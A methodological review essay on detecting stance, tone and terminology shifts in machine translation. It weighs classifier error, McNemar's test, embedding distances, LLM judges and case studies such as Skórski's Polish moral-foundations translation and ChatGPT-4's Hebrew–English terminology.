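With 1,000 texts and this much random error, the smallest net shift the test can detect is roughly two percentage points. Detecting a smaller shift requires more texts. Artificial distortions may also be easier to detect than real ones, because a researcher who rewrites a text to sound neutral probably changes more than a cautious translator does.

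*Lost in Translation* (2026) takes a similar check further. It compares language models' stereotyping scores on test items in English and in translation, so its results don't concern translators' accuracy, but its method can be used here too. The study first reworded the items in English, keeping their meaning, and scored those versions as well. The average gap between the original and reworded English served as a noise floor, the gap to expect when nothing relevant has changed. Individual items varied almost as much under rewording as under translation. The study then raised the probability of the stereotyped answer by known amounts and reran the whole procedure 200 times for each amount. A study of stance could estimate its own noise floor by having people reword the source texts in their original language and counting how many labels change.

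### Twelve models, none reliable everywhere

Shafiabadi and Yvon applied their framework to twelve multilingual models. None reliably preserved stance in all the language directions tested (a language direction is an ordered pair, such as French to English).

That standard is demanding because a model fails it by doing badly in a single direction. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a study tested ten directions at the 5% level, a model with no lean would have a 40% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). All twelve models failing would still be very unlikely by chance if their results were independent. But results are not independent when the models translate the same texts and the same program supplies the labels, because a quirk in the texts or labels could affect every model. Dividing the 5% limit by the number of tests is the usual remedy for repeated testing, but it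 doesn't correct for shared quirks.

The finding is good evidence that a high quality score doesn't guarantee that a translation preserves the text's stance. It is much weaker evidence of a common political lean, since one model could fail in both directions by making texts milder from German to French and harsher from French to German. The earlier *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) compared three openly available translation models for five languages on two parallel corpora. Its tests indicated shifts in sentiment, but with no consistent direction.

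### How a weak classifier creates a false shift

The program that assigns the labels is a classifier, usually a neural network trained on texts that people labelled by hand. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 source texts with perfect translations, 400 source texts and their translations are hostile. The source-language classifier correctly labels 90% of the hostile texts, and the target-language classifier 80%. Each wrongly labels 5% of the other 600 texts as hostile.

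The first classifier then labels 360 + 30 = 390 source texts "against", and the second labels 320 + 30 = 350 translations "against". If the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, about 100 texts seem to leave the "against" group and about 60 seem to enter it. McNemar's statistic is (100 − 60)² / (100 + 60) = 10, the same as in the first table, so the test can't distinguish a perfect translator from one that softens hostile texts.

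Gaps like this are likely in practice. *Understanding LLM Performance Gaps*, a report by Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Vaškevičius and colleagues for NATO's strategic communications centre, is about how LLMs handle stance and sentiment in small languages. The risk is greatest when a study compares English with a language that has little training text, which is also where people most expect English to have an influence.

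If a researcher knows how often a classifier recognizes hostile texts (r) and how often it wrongly labels others as hostile (f), there is a simple correction:

true share = (labelled share − f) / (r − f)

This gives (0.39 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.40 for the source texts and (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40 for the translations, so the false shift disappears.

It is difficult to estimate r accurately enough. An estimate of 80% from 200 hand-labelled hostile texts has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 37% to 43%. That range is too wide to confirm a three-point shift. The people who label the translations also have to read them without seeing the originals. If the researcher copies each source text's label onto its translation instead, the researcher is assuming that nothing shifted, which is what the study is meant to test.

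Bianchi and colleagues distinguish "classifier bias", which skews the labels in both languages the same way, from "transformation bias", which appears only after translation. They used reviews from the consumer website Trustpilot, where the reviewers had stated their gender. Men had written 52% of the Italian reviews. Classifiers attributed 56% of the Italian texts to men, but 64% of Google's English translations. For German, the true share was 50%, and the classifiers' figures were 49% for the originals and 61% for the translations. These increases suggest that translation made the reviewers sound more male, but an English classifier that attributed too many texts of any kind to men would produce the same result. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the classifiers have similar biases in both languages.

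Translation preserved sentiment better in their tests. When DeepL translated Spanish tweets into English, the balance of positive and negative barely changed. But they counted fear, anger and sadness all as "negative", so the tests would have missed a translation that turned an angry tweet into a sad one.

Bianchi and colleagues also had a tool paraphrase English tweets, which required only one classifier because the language stayed the same. The number of tweets classified as hateful fell sharply. In one case, the tool dropped the word "Savage" from an insult about Indians. The tool softened the tweets without translating them, although the researchers attribute the result partly to the particular tool.

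### Using one classifier for both languages

Getting around the problem by translating everything into English and using one English classifier would make the test of translation circular, because the classifier would process only a translation system's version of the original. According to *The Devil is in the Details* (Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), researchers who study armed conflict often machine-translate foreign reports before analysing them, and rarely evaluate how this affects the models that process the text afterwards.

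Another option is a classifier that works in several languages. *Zero-shot cross-lingual stance detection via adversarial language adaptation* describes one trained to ignore which language a text is in. Its training data includes translated texts, and in tests on texts about vaccine hesitancy in English, French, German and Italian, it did better than comparable models trained without them. Training on translations could cause trouble here, though. If a softened translation keeps the label "against" from its original, the classifier learns to treat the softened wording as hostile, and may later miss the softening a researcher is looking for.

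Cultural differences also make shifts harder to measure. People in two countries may disagree about how insulting the same phrase is, so two accurate classifiers would label it differently. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* that labels change in translation, particularly in culturally sensitive domains, and that LLMs can amplify this change.

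The most convincing design is probably to run one classifier on machine translations and professional human translations of the same texts. Both versions would be in the target language, so the design avoids comparing across languages. If the classifier labelled 350 of the human translations hostile and 320 of the machine translations, its weakness in that language would affect both counts, and McNemar's test could compare the labels pair by pair. Some doubt would remain, because the classifier may react to the style of machine translations as well as their stance. Because the human translations are the baseline, the design would also miss any softening common to both versions.

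### Measuring distance instead of stance

Some researchers do without categories and measure how far a translation has moved. Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl (2026), in *Degree Zero of Translation*, start from an interlinear translation, a word-for-word version that keeps the order of the original. They treat it as close to a translation without any choices in it. A network turns each chapter of the real translation and of the interlinear version into an embedding, and they subtract one from the other:

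V(intervention) = V(translation) − V(interlinear)

The length of this "intervention vector" indicates how much the translator did beyond replacing the words. The researchers tested it on 74 translations of the New Testament into five languages, which they had sorted into four types, from literal to paraphrase. In English and French, the average length increased with each type, as expected. In Italian and Polish, it distinguished the two freer types from the two stricter ones, but not the types within each group. When individual translations were compared, the method found a significant difference in 90% of English pairs but only 48% of Spanish pairs.

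Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl concede that an interlinear version already involves choices, since someone had to pick each word. In a political text, for example, someone would have to decide whether the neutral word for *Regime* is "regime" or "government". Distances also differ between languages, with medians of 0.31 to 0.48 in English and 0.44 to 0.66 in Spanish, possibly because some languages require more restructuring of the Greek than others. A longer vector in Spanish therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the translator took more liberties.

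For politics, the main drawback is that a vector's length doesn't show which way the content shifted. A translator who softens every accusation and one who sharpens every accusation could produce equally long vectors. In principle, one could measure how far each vector points along a line from texts that defend a government to texts that attack it, but only in an embedding that has such a line.

Lerner and colleagues propose measuring shifts with a network trained to recognize political positions. They train it on 3,219 party programmes in 40 languages, along with parliamentary debates and newspaper articles. They would then group texts and translations by similarity, and count a translation as biased if it falls in a different group from its source. In preliminary tests, a network trained only to recognize positions still grouped texts partly by language. They reduce this by also training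 the network to give similar numbers to matching sentences in two languages. However, human translators shift texts too, so a network that learns to treat their versions as equivalent may learn to ignore those shifts.

Ordinary embeddings are less sensitive. *Targum* (2026), the larger collection from which the 74 New Testament translations came, reports that most pairs of its translations had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Counting the edits needed to turn one text into another picked up differences in wording that the embeddings partly obscured. So translations could average 0.889, which *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) treats as a sign of high fidelity, even if many insults had changed. A low score can also mislead. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found a mean of only 0.71 for Chinese translations of English posts about personal disputes,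 and warns that a good translation can score low if it replaces slang with a local equivalent.

Some methods use similarity as a filter. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) flags a translation as biased only if certain names or keywords differ from a human reference and the similarity also falls below a threshold. If a system wrote "rioters" for "demonstrators" in an otherwise faithful paragraph, the similarity would probably stay high, so the method would not flag the change.

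A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how much good translators differ. *PaliBench* (2026), a test set of classical Buddhist texts, compares each machine translation with three human ones and divides its distance from them by the typical distance between the human translations. A value below 1 means the machine translation differs from the human ones less than they typically differ from each other. This ratio is useful for any text with several published translations, though it too measures only the amount of change.

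### A test on party manifestos

Boratyn, Brzyski and colleagues apply the invariance idea to political texts in *Is Textual Similarity Invariant under Machine Translation?* (2026). They test whether the similarity between paragraphs stays the same after translation, using more than 2,800 party platforms in 28 languages and English translations from the EU's eTranslation service. If two paragraphs on pensions resemble each other in Polish, and a third on defence resembles neither, the English versions should show the same pattern. Political scientists who compare parties across countries depend on this because they often work from translations.

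PulseAugur's *Study finds machine translation distorts textual similarity in political manifestos*, a short summary of the paper, reports that ten languages passed and four showed detectable distortion. The other half of the 28 languages fall in neither group. The researchers repeated the analysis with different embedding models. This helps because a single model that handles one language badly would show distortion that isn't there, as a weak classifier does.

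The test can miss a consistent shift in one direction. If a system made every paragraph slightly milder, the distances between paragraphs could stay much the same. Translations from the ten languages that passed are probably safe for sorting manifestos by content, but parties could still sound more moderate in English than in the original. The study also tested a dedicated translation service rather than an English-centric LLM.

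### Back-translation

A reader who doesn't know the target language can have a system translate the translation back and compare the result with the original. Both texts are then in the same language, so the comparison needs only one classifier, but the second translation adds its own errors and can also undo errors made in the first. If a system translates *mintió* ("lied") as "misled", and then "misled" as *engañó* ("deceived"), the Spanish version ends up about as harsh as it began, even though the English reader got a milder word.

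Back-translated text also stays close to its source for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared how language models internally represent concepts in native Hausa and Yoruba writing and in translated texts. The median similarity was 0.34 for human translations, 0.40 for machine translations and 0.76 for native texts translated into English and back. The paper does not count the high figure as independent confirmation, because the back-translated sentences were made from the native ones. The low figure for human translations also does not mean that they were bad.

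### LLMs as judges

The newest option is to ask an LLM whether a translation is milder, harsher or differently slanted than the original. Unlike a classifier with three labels, an LLM can detect that "should consider her position" is weaker than "must resign" and explain why.

Judges are good at finding changes of fact. In *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026), a model writes questions that should be answerable from either text, then checks whether the source and translation give the same answers. The method found omissions and contradictions that standard scores missed, and worked particularly well on confused names and relations. It would probably have caught the posts on X that moved an event from Spain to France. It is less clear whether questions with checkable answers would catch a change of tone.

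For stance and ethics, even the right answer is hard to establish. *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes basic difficulties in evaluating the ethical stance of machine translations, whether the evaluator is a program or a person. A judge may also share the translator's habits. An English-centric model that rates "misled" as a natural translation of *mintió* ("lied") may not flag the softening when another model writes it, and the risk is greater if both models come from the same developer. When a system already uses LLM judges to choose among its candidate translations, measuring the result with the same judges would largely confirm their earlier choices.

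Researchers can check an LLM judge much as they check a statistical test, by planting harsher and milder shifts in translations and seeing whether it finds both equally reliably. They can also swap the order of two versions to see whether its preference changes, and compare its marks with those of human readers. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for machine-translated test questions by having human experts and LLM judges each mark the faulty stretches of text. For political texts, the human readers should differ in their politics, as should the coders of a close reading.

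## Is moral and emotional force lost in translation?

Current models usually preserve the kind of moral complaint in a text. Whether they preserve the complaint's force is much less certain and seems to depend on how the user asks for the translation.

The suspicion that machine translation softens texts predates LLMs. Kabir and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mohammad Salameh and others, which found that Arabic social media posts often lost their sentiment or became neutral when translated into English. If this still happens, people who read foreign political writing in translation get a calmer picture than the original writers gave.

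### Fifty thousand moral posts in Polish

The largest test is Maciej Skórski's *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*. It uses moral foundations, five types of concern that psychologists use to classify moral language: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, an angry post about children taken from their parents appeals to care, and a complaint that nobody respects the police appeals to authority.

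Skórski started with 51,744 English posts that trained annotators had labelled by moral foundation. About a third came from Reddit, where people discussed US and French politics or asked strangers to judge their behaviour. The rest came from Twitter and included a collection of hate speech and posts on subjects such as Black Lives Matter, MeToo, a US election and a hurricane. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated all the posts into Polish for about $200.

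Skórski compared the English posts with their Polish translations in several ways. The average cosine similarity between a post and its translation, measured with the embedding network LaBSE, was 0.889, against about 0.30 for random pairs. Skórski also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which, much like the test on party manifestos, checks whether posts that resemble each other in English still do so in Polish. The CKA was 0.860, where 1 would mean that the whole pattern of resemblances had survived.

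The most informative test used classifiers that predict from the text which foundations the annotators had marked. A classifier's AUROC for "care", for example, is how often it scores a randomly chosen post with that label higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
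| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

For care, the classifier ranks about 85 of 100 pairs correctly in English and 84 in Polish. The gap between the languages is sometimes larger within a single collection, up to 0.047 for authority in the All Lives Matter tweets. Skórski also trained a larger network separately on each language and got similar results.

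Finally, an LLM judge graded about 200 translations from each of the ten collections. It found 94.6% clean, 3.9% with minor faults and 1.5% with errors. The minor faults include softened tone, inconsistent slang and formatting problems. The errors include bad grammar, reversed meanings, untranslated passages and needless refusals. Even if every minor fault were softened tone, the judge would have flagged softening in only 3.9% of translations.

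### What the Polish study could not detect

Skórski's prompts told Claude to preserve tone exactly, including vulgarity, sarcasm and aggression, and to use natural Polish equivalents for slang and swearing. The study therefore shows what Claude can do when instructed to keep a text's force. Skórski did not test Claude's default behaviour, which is what someone gets by just typing "translate this".

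The prompt may even have made some posts harsher. Its instructions for tweets list "smh" (short for "shaking my head") among the abbreviations to leave unchanged, but the sample translation in the same prompt replaces it with *no kurwa*, an obscenity about as strong as "fuck". In Skórski's own example of distorted tone, a Reddit user asked about "sleeping with" a woman, and the Polish version used a much cruder verb. The audit has no separate counts of softened and hardened posts, so it can't show which was more common.

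The judge was another Claude Sonnet model, so it may favor the same Polish phrasing as the translator. Skórski had also refined the prompts with the help of an LLM judge that assessed the same qualities, such as tone and slang, so high marks for them are less surprising. The measures also differ on which posts were hardest to translate. The hurricane tweets have the lowest average similarity (0.843) but one of the highest marks from the judge (9.5 out of 10). The French politics posts have one of the lowest marks (8.5) but nearly the highest CKA.

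Some of the moral content was never translated. The prompts kept hashtags such as #MeToo in English, along with Reddit's "NTA" ("not the asshole") and "YTA" ("you're the asshole"), the verdicts people visit that forum to get. A classifier could use these clues in either version.

If the model softened every post equally, the classifiers would probably miss it. AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks the posts, and the ranking could stay the same if every post lost a fifth of its anger. A foundation also describes the subject of a moral concern rather than its strength, so "The police murdered him" and "he died after police used force" can both count as care. In the hate speech collection, where softening would matter a great deal, the care classifier scored only 0.506 in English. That is close to chance, so its score of 0.510 in Polish doesn't show that the translation preserved anything.

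In nearly all the gaps Skórski found, the Polish was slightly harder to classify. The translations may have lost a little moral content, or LaBSE may represent Polish less well than English. For authority, where the gaps are widest, Skórski suggests that Poles express the concept differently. But these Polish posts are translations and keep the labels annotators gave the English originals, so they contain hardly any evidence about how Poles write. Skórski acknowledges that native speakers would have to relabel a sample to measure such differences. Their ratings could also show whether a post that sounds furious in English still sounds furious in Polish.

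Whereas Skórski translated out of English, Cheng and Hale (2026), in *Beyond English*, translated Chinese texts into English, with less success. They used Google Translate on texts that included 1,453 moral scenarios written by native speakers and about 1,500 sentences from news websites, then ran English word lists and classifiers on the translations. They found the approach insufficient and reported a "substantial loss of cultural information". A language model trained on labelled examples and applied directly to the Chinese texts did better.

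The loss could come from the translation or from the English tools, because the study tests them together. Skórski's larger network was trained on translated posts, so it could adapt to their wording. The English tools had no such training and may have missed a moral concern that the translation expressed in an unusual way. The two studies' results are therefore compatible, although neither study measured how strong the moral language was.

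### A pull towards neutral

The best evidence for softening comes from Havaldar, Stein and colleagues' *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025). They simply told models to translate a text from one language into another. They studied politeness, intimacy and formality rather than morality, but an insult or an angry demand is also impolite. To score style from 0 to 1, they trained a separate network for each language on texts that native speakers had rated. One Wikipedia editor's comment to another, "This has already been debated to death", has a politeness score of 0.024.

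Native speakers' comments varied widely in politeness, but comments translated from English clustered around the middle. The table shows the standard deviation of the politeness scores, which measures their spread.

| Language | Native comments | Translations from English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Very rude and very polite comments both became rare in translation. This flattening makes polite comments less polite and rude ones milder, so it has the same effect on a hostile post as softening.

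When Havaldar and colleagues told GPT-4 to preserve the style, the correlation between the politeness of the source text and that of the translation rose from 0.53 to 0.60 on average. For formality, it rose from 0.48 to 0.64. Giving the model examples of how native speakers write in the same style raised the correlations further, to 0.70 and 0.75. Two standard quality scores hardly changed in any of these comparisons, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the improvement. Skórski's instruction to keep the tone probably helped too, though the instruction may matter less for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much newer than GPT-4.

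The scoring networks may make the flattening look larger than it is, because they were trained on native writing and networks tend to predict scores near the average for unfamiliar kinds of text. The native and translated comments also had different authors. If English-speaking Wikipedia editors are less extreme than Japanese ones, part of the difference in spread is not due to translation.

### When mild feelings come out stronger

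Kabir and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They took about 1,150 English tweets that people had labelled by four degrees of depression, a second set labelled by type of irony, and 600 Amazon reviews, which they expected to depend much less on culture. Six systems, including Google Translate and Claude Sonnet 4, translated the texts into Bengali and Greek. Three LLMs then labelled each translation by majority vote, and native speakers settled the ambiguous cases. The table shows how often the new label matched the original. Each range covers the six systems and both languages, with the translating LLMs given a plain prompt.

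| Original label | Translations with the same label |
|---|---|
| Severely depressed | 77.7–88.9% |
| Moderately depressed | 53.5–62.2% |
| Mildly depressed | 46.9–58.7% |
| Not depressed | 40.4–57.1% |
| Situational irony | 20.6–33.2% |
| "Other" irony | 0.5–4.0% |
| Negative review | 90.5–96.0% |
| Neutral review | 39.5–48.0% |
| Positive review | 89.5–92.0% |

Tweets below the top level often moved to a more severe one. At face value, translation made people sound more depressed than they were.

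The labelling alone could produce the same pattern. People labelled the English tweets and LLMs labelled the translations, so if LLMs tend to give higher depression ratings than people do, the labels would drift upwards even after a perfect translation. The severe tweets would then keep their label most often, because there is no higher level. The irony results also look like a labelling problem. Random choice among the four irony labels would match a quarter of the time, so a match of 4% or less suggests that the LLMs hardly ever chose "other". Native speakers also labelled a sample, and their agreement with the LLMs was only fair to moderate. Having the same LLMs label the English tweets would show how much of the drift comes from translation, but Kabir and colleagues report no such check.

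Their examples of changed wording, some stronger than the original and some weaker, are more convincing. Besides the plain prompt, they tried one that asked the model to translate from the perspective of a married, educated, middle-class local man. Native speakers noticed that this prompt could turn "I feel uneasy" into "this is driving me crazy", but also "suicide" into "dark thoughts". One tweet used "b!tch" playfully. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini chose a Greek word for a prostitute, which is much harsher than the tweet. The local-perspective version just had "woman", which loses the insult altogether.

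Over the whole collection, the local-perspective prompt made little difference, lowering the correlation between old and new labels by less than 0.01. Greek preserved irony better than Bengali did, which Kabir and colleagues attribute to Greece's cultural closeness to the English-speaking world. But the comparison includes only these two languages, so other differences between them could explain the result equally well.

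### Older systems and notorious errors

The sentiment study by Hartung and colleagues tested systems that predate the use of LLMs for translation. It compared texts within one language, which avoids the problem of classifiers being more accurate in some languages than in others. For example, the researchers compared the English text of a TED talk with a machine translation of the German version, and with the English text after it had been translated into German and back.

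Most of the comparisons were statistically significant, which isn't surprising when some language pairs had several hundred thousand lines. But shifts that appeared in the TED talks usually did not appear in the second collection, of news stories. The only consistent shift was in the open-source system Argos Translate, whose German-to-English translations moved towards neutral in both collections. This is slight evidence of softening. Talks and news stories also contain less anger than political posts, so a system has less to soften.

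None of these studies asked ordinary readers what opinion they formed from a translation. *Transitude* (Al Sharou and Moorkens, 2024), a two-year Irish project that began in December 2023, planned to give Syrian and Iraqi refugees and asylum seekers in Ireland machine translations of 30 posts about subjects such as immigration, racism and political parties. It would then examine the opinions these readers formed and the distortions that could have influenced them. The early results instead cover attitudes to machine translation. Of 500 tweets about it, 221 expressed dissatisfaction with its quality and 68 were positive.

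The project's leader has since published *When Machine-generated Mistranslation on Social Media Becomes Misinformation* (Al Sharou, 2025), a study of four notorious errors by Meta's automatic translation. Al Sharou leaves interviews with affected users to future research, so the study doesn't show how the refugees understood the posts. Two of the four errors made harmless texts sound violent. In 2017 Facebook translated a Palestinian builder's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police detained him for several hours. In 2023 Instagram inserted the word "terrorist" into the English versions of some Palestinian users' profiles. The originals contained the word "Palestinian", a flag emoji and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God".

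These errors are the reverse of softening, but Al Sharou chose cases that major news outlets had reported. A softened insult is unlikely to get anyone arrested or make the news, so such cases would include few examples of softening even if softening were common. Al Sharou also describes a 2022 study by Narayanan of headlines that Facebook translated from English into Tamil. Among sarcastic and specialist headlines, 30% of the translations did not accurately reflect the original meaning. One turned a headline that criticised Donald Trump into one that was neutral or even favourable to him.

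### How these findings can all be true

A system that flattens emotion can pass most of these tests. If five invented posts score 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10 for anger, and a translator moves each score a quarter of the way towards 5, the scores become 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5 and 8. The angriest post is now milder and the mildest is angrier, and the spread has shrunk by about as much as in the Spanish comments above. The average is still 5, so a search for an overall lean, like the one by Hartung and colleagues, would find nothing. The order is unchanged, so a ranking test like Skórski's could show no gap. The correlation between the old and new scores is also 1.

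The same system could therefore strengthen some mild texts, as Kabir and colleagues describe, and tone down extreme ones, as Havaldar and colleagues found. Either change would preserve broad categories, since a scathing product review is still negative when translation makes it slightly less angry. Finer categories are easier to alter, and a small change can move a tweet from one level of depression to the next.

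How much this flattening misleads readers depends on what they read. Over a varied set of talks, posts and reviews, the changes would largely cancel out. But in a feed of furious political posts, almost all the posts are angry, so flattening makes nearly all of them milder. The stance tests would miss much of this because they count only changes of label.

Rare but serious errors hardly affect any of these averages. If a system inserted "terrorist" into ten profiles out of 50,000, the mean similarity and the classifier scores would barely change, even though ten people would appear to have described themselves as terrorists.

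## Do models replace contested political terms?

Models sometimes replace contested terms, but in the clearest reported case the replacements leaned left when translating in one direction and right in the other. A contested term is a name that takes a side, such as "terrorist" or "militant" for the same gunman. A replaced term is easier to spot than a softened tone because the analyst can check a single word. Judging whether the new word changed the politics is harder, because a name that sounds partisan in one language may be routine in another.

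### "Judea and Samaria" in Hebrew and English

*Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) compares how ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translated politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English. It examines terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the biblical name that Israel's government uses for the West Bank. ChatGPT-4 tended to moderate texts in a left-leaning direction when translating into English, and leaned right when translating into Hebrew. Claude and Gemini stayed closer to the source.

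A fixed political preference doesn't easily explain a lean that reverses. ChatGPT-4 may instead have favoured whichever term is more usual in the target language. In English, "the West Bank" is the usual name, and "Judea and Samaria" signals support for Israel's claim to the territory. In Hebrew, *Yehuda ve-Shomron* (Judea and Samaria) is the official name and a very common one. Many English-language news organizations, including the BBC, avoid calling people terrorists in their own words, whereas Hebrew news reports routinely use *mehabel* ("terrorist") for Palestinian attackers. A translator who always picked the usual term would produce both halves of the result:

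| Term in the source text | Usual term in the target language | Apparent lean |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew *Yehuda ve-Shomron* | "the West Bank" | Left |
| English "the West Bank" | *Yehuda ve-Shomron* | Right |
| Hebrew *mehabel* | "militant" or "gunman" | Left |
| English "militant" | *mehabel* | Right |

This would be a case of Toury's law of growing standardization. It would also fit poorly with the idea that models carry English norms into every language, because the Hebrew translations moved towards Israeli usage. Levit and colleagues point out that Hebrew is particularly challenging to translate into because it has comparatively little training text. Most Hebrew text was written in Israel, so a model that learns which words are usual in Hebrew largely learns Israeli usage.

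The example also raises the question of what counts as a faithful translation. Suppose an Israeli army spokesman says in Hebrew that soldiers made arrests in *Yehuda ve-Shomron*. This is the army's standard term, and many Hebrew readers would hardly notice it. "Judea and Samaria" keeps his words but makes him sound more politically committed in English than he did in Hebrew. "The West Bank" sounds as routine as the original but removes a name that Israel's government chose deliberately. A professional translator might add a clause to keep both names, as in "the West Bank, which the army calls Judea and Samaria". An analyst who counts every replaced term as bias is assuming that "Judea and Samaria" is the correct translation.

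To help distinguish a political lean from a preference for common words, researchers could test models on texts whose writers deliberately avoid the usual term. Settlers may write "Judea and Samaria" in an English newsletter, and a left-wing Israeli columnist may write "the occupied territories" in Hebrew. A model that leans left should replace the settlers' term and keep the columnist's, while one that merely favors common words should tend to replace both. The newsletter would have to be translated into a language other than Hebrew, such as French, because "Judea and Samaria" is the usual term in Hebrew.

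Developers have since replaced all three models, and a more recent study suggests that newer ones may not behave like ChatGPT-4. Asscher and colleagues built translation scenarios in six languages in which ethical principles conflict, such as loyalty to the source text and some other duty. They found that current models mostly default to "faithful representation" of the source, and vary in how well they can follow a different principle when told to. The study covers many kinds of ethical conflict, so it doesn't show how current models translate *Yehuda ve-Shomron*. But Levit and colleagues found the same default in Claude and Gemini.

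Human translators have toned down Hebrew texts for English readers too. In *The ideological manipulation of Hebrew literature in English translation*, Asscher compared Hebrew literary works with the English translations that American publishers brought out in the 1970s and 1980s. Translators had subdued the "problematic" aspects of historically or ethically charged material for a largely Jewish readership. Some of the difference between a Hebrew text and ChatGPT-4's English version might therefore also appear in a professional translation. But those literary translators had different readers and purposes from today's news translators, so a proper baseline would need new human translations of the texts ChatGPT-4 translated.

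### Rival names for places

The same explanation fits NHK's Chinese subtitles, which called the Senkaku Islands "Diaoyu". Diaoyu is the usual name in Chinese, so a system that tends to choose common words would use it even without any bias about who owns the islands, though the effect on viewers is the same with or without such bias.

Translating a place name is especially easy to confuse with answering questions about the place. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' responses to ten prompts about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English. It doesn't show whether a model would keep the name "Republic of China" when translating a text. The paper's introduction also describes Taiwan as a sovereign state, which is one of the positions in the dispute.

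A comparable translation test would be simple to build. Researchers could write the same sentence with "Taiwan", "Taiwan, China" and "the Republic of China", have a model translate each version, and count how often it keeps each name. If the model often shortened "Taiwan, China" to "Taiwan" but never changed "the Republic of China", it would be favouring one side. If it often changed both to "Taiwan", it would be removing the political signal from both.

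### The vocabulary of the Gaza war

Sawalha and Abu Al-Nahel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Translation in Times of Geopolitical Crisis*, note that Arabic writers commonly say "the occupation" where others say "Israel", and "Israeli Occupation Forces" instead of "Israel Defense Forces". They had an AI system, which they do not name, translate a Hebrew text containing terms that pro-Palestinian readers would reject, once with no further instruction and once with an instruction to align the result with a pro-Palestinian stance. They saw no difference between the two translations.

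Sawalha and Abu Al-Nahel suggest that the system either missed the ideological framing or had been programmed to stay neutral, and they see the result as a sign that AI is unreliable for polarized texts. But a translation that keeps the original labels is better for a reader who wants to know what the Hebrew author wrote. The two professionals in Bánhegyi's experiment adapted their vocabulary to each client, which made their translations more useful to the parties but less accurate as a record of the source. One text and one unnamed system can't show how AI systems usually respond to such instructions. Havaldar and colleagues did get a measurable effect when they told GPT-4 to preserve a text's style, so instructions can change at least some aspects of a translation.

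*AI Translation of the Gaza-Israel War Terminology* (Al-Jarf, 2025) has the largest collection of war vocabulary. Al-Jarf took 250 terms from mainstream media, about two-thirds of them English and the rest Arabic, and had Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translate each into the other language. The two systems gave identical correct translations for 48% of the terms. Al-Jarf scored the translations for accuracy, not political lean, but some of the terms are highly partisan. Both systems translated "herds of settlers" with the equally insulting Arabic phrase it comes from. Both also turned "Saif Al-Quds" back into the Arabic for "Sword of Jerusalem", Hamas's name for its May 2021 fighting with Israel, rather than replacing it with Israel's name for the operation, "Guardian of the Walls".

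These examples are only weak evidence against the idea that systems automatically replace loaded terms with neutral ones, because Al-Jarf entered most terms on their own. A system given only "herds of settlers" can do little except translate the words. The lack of context also caused mistakes that have no political meaning. Google Translate gave "head of the workers" for "chief of staff", translated "mortar" as the building material, and rendered "carpet bombing" with a reference to actual carpets. A researcher who counted such mistakes as reframing would wrongly conclude that the system reduced the authority of military titles in Arabic.

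### What DeepL's verbs can show

Sharkey looked for a political lean in less obvious words. He took German sentences from two educational articles that describe left and right in similar language, edited them, and had DeepL translate them into English in December 2023. He chose DeepL over an LLM because its results were reproducible, so he could attribute changes in the translation to his edits.

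One of the articles, on US parties, produced the contrast between Democrats who "are in favour of social change" and Republicans who "advocate social stability". The other, from the tutoring website Sofatutor, explains what left and right mean:

| Side | German sentence | Literal meaning | DeepL's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | *Dabei steht die Freiheit der Allgemeinheit über der individuellen.* | The public's freedom stands above the individual's. | The freedom of the general public takes precedence over individual freedom. |
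| Right | *Dabei steht die individuelle Freiheit über die soziale Gleichheit.* | A person's freedom stands above social equality. | Individual freedom is prioritised over social equality. |

Sharkey interprets this pair like the other one. In his view, "is prioritised" draws attention to the people doing the ranking, while "takes precedence" makes the left's ranking look natural. He attributes the left-wing bias he sees to the human translations the system learned from, reasoning that people who become professional translators may be more likely to lean left.

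The German sentences differ in grammar as well as politics. The first ends in "the individual", leaving the reader to supply "freedom" again. The second contains a grammatical error. It uses the accusative after *steht über* ("stands above"), where standard German requires the dative, *über der sozialen Gleichheit*. The accusative belongs with *stellen über* ("to place above"), which describes somebody ranking one thing over another, so DeepL may have chosen "is prioritised" because of the case ending. Correcting the error and translating the sentence again would test this.

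The political reading of the verbs is also uncertain. Sharkey calls "is prioritised" an active phrase, but it is a passive that names nobody, and discourse analysts usually see such passives as a way to hide who acted. He also interprets active wording differently across experiments. When DeepL made a boy throw his head back and a girl lay hers back, he read the more vigorous verb as a bias in favour of males. When DeepL used the more active wording for the political right, he read it as a bias against the right. Either interpretation could be defended on its own, but a researcher free to choose between them can find a bias in almost any pair of verbs.

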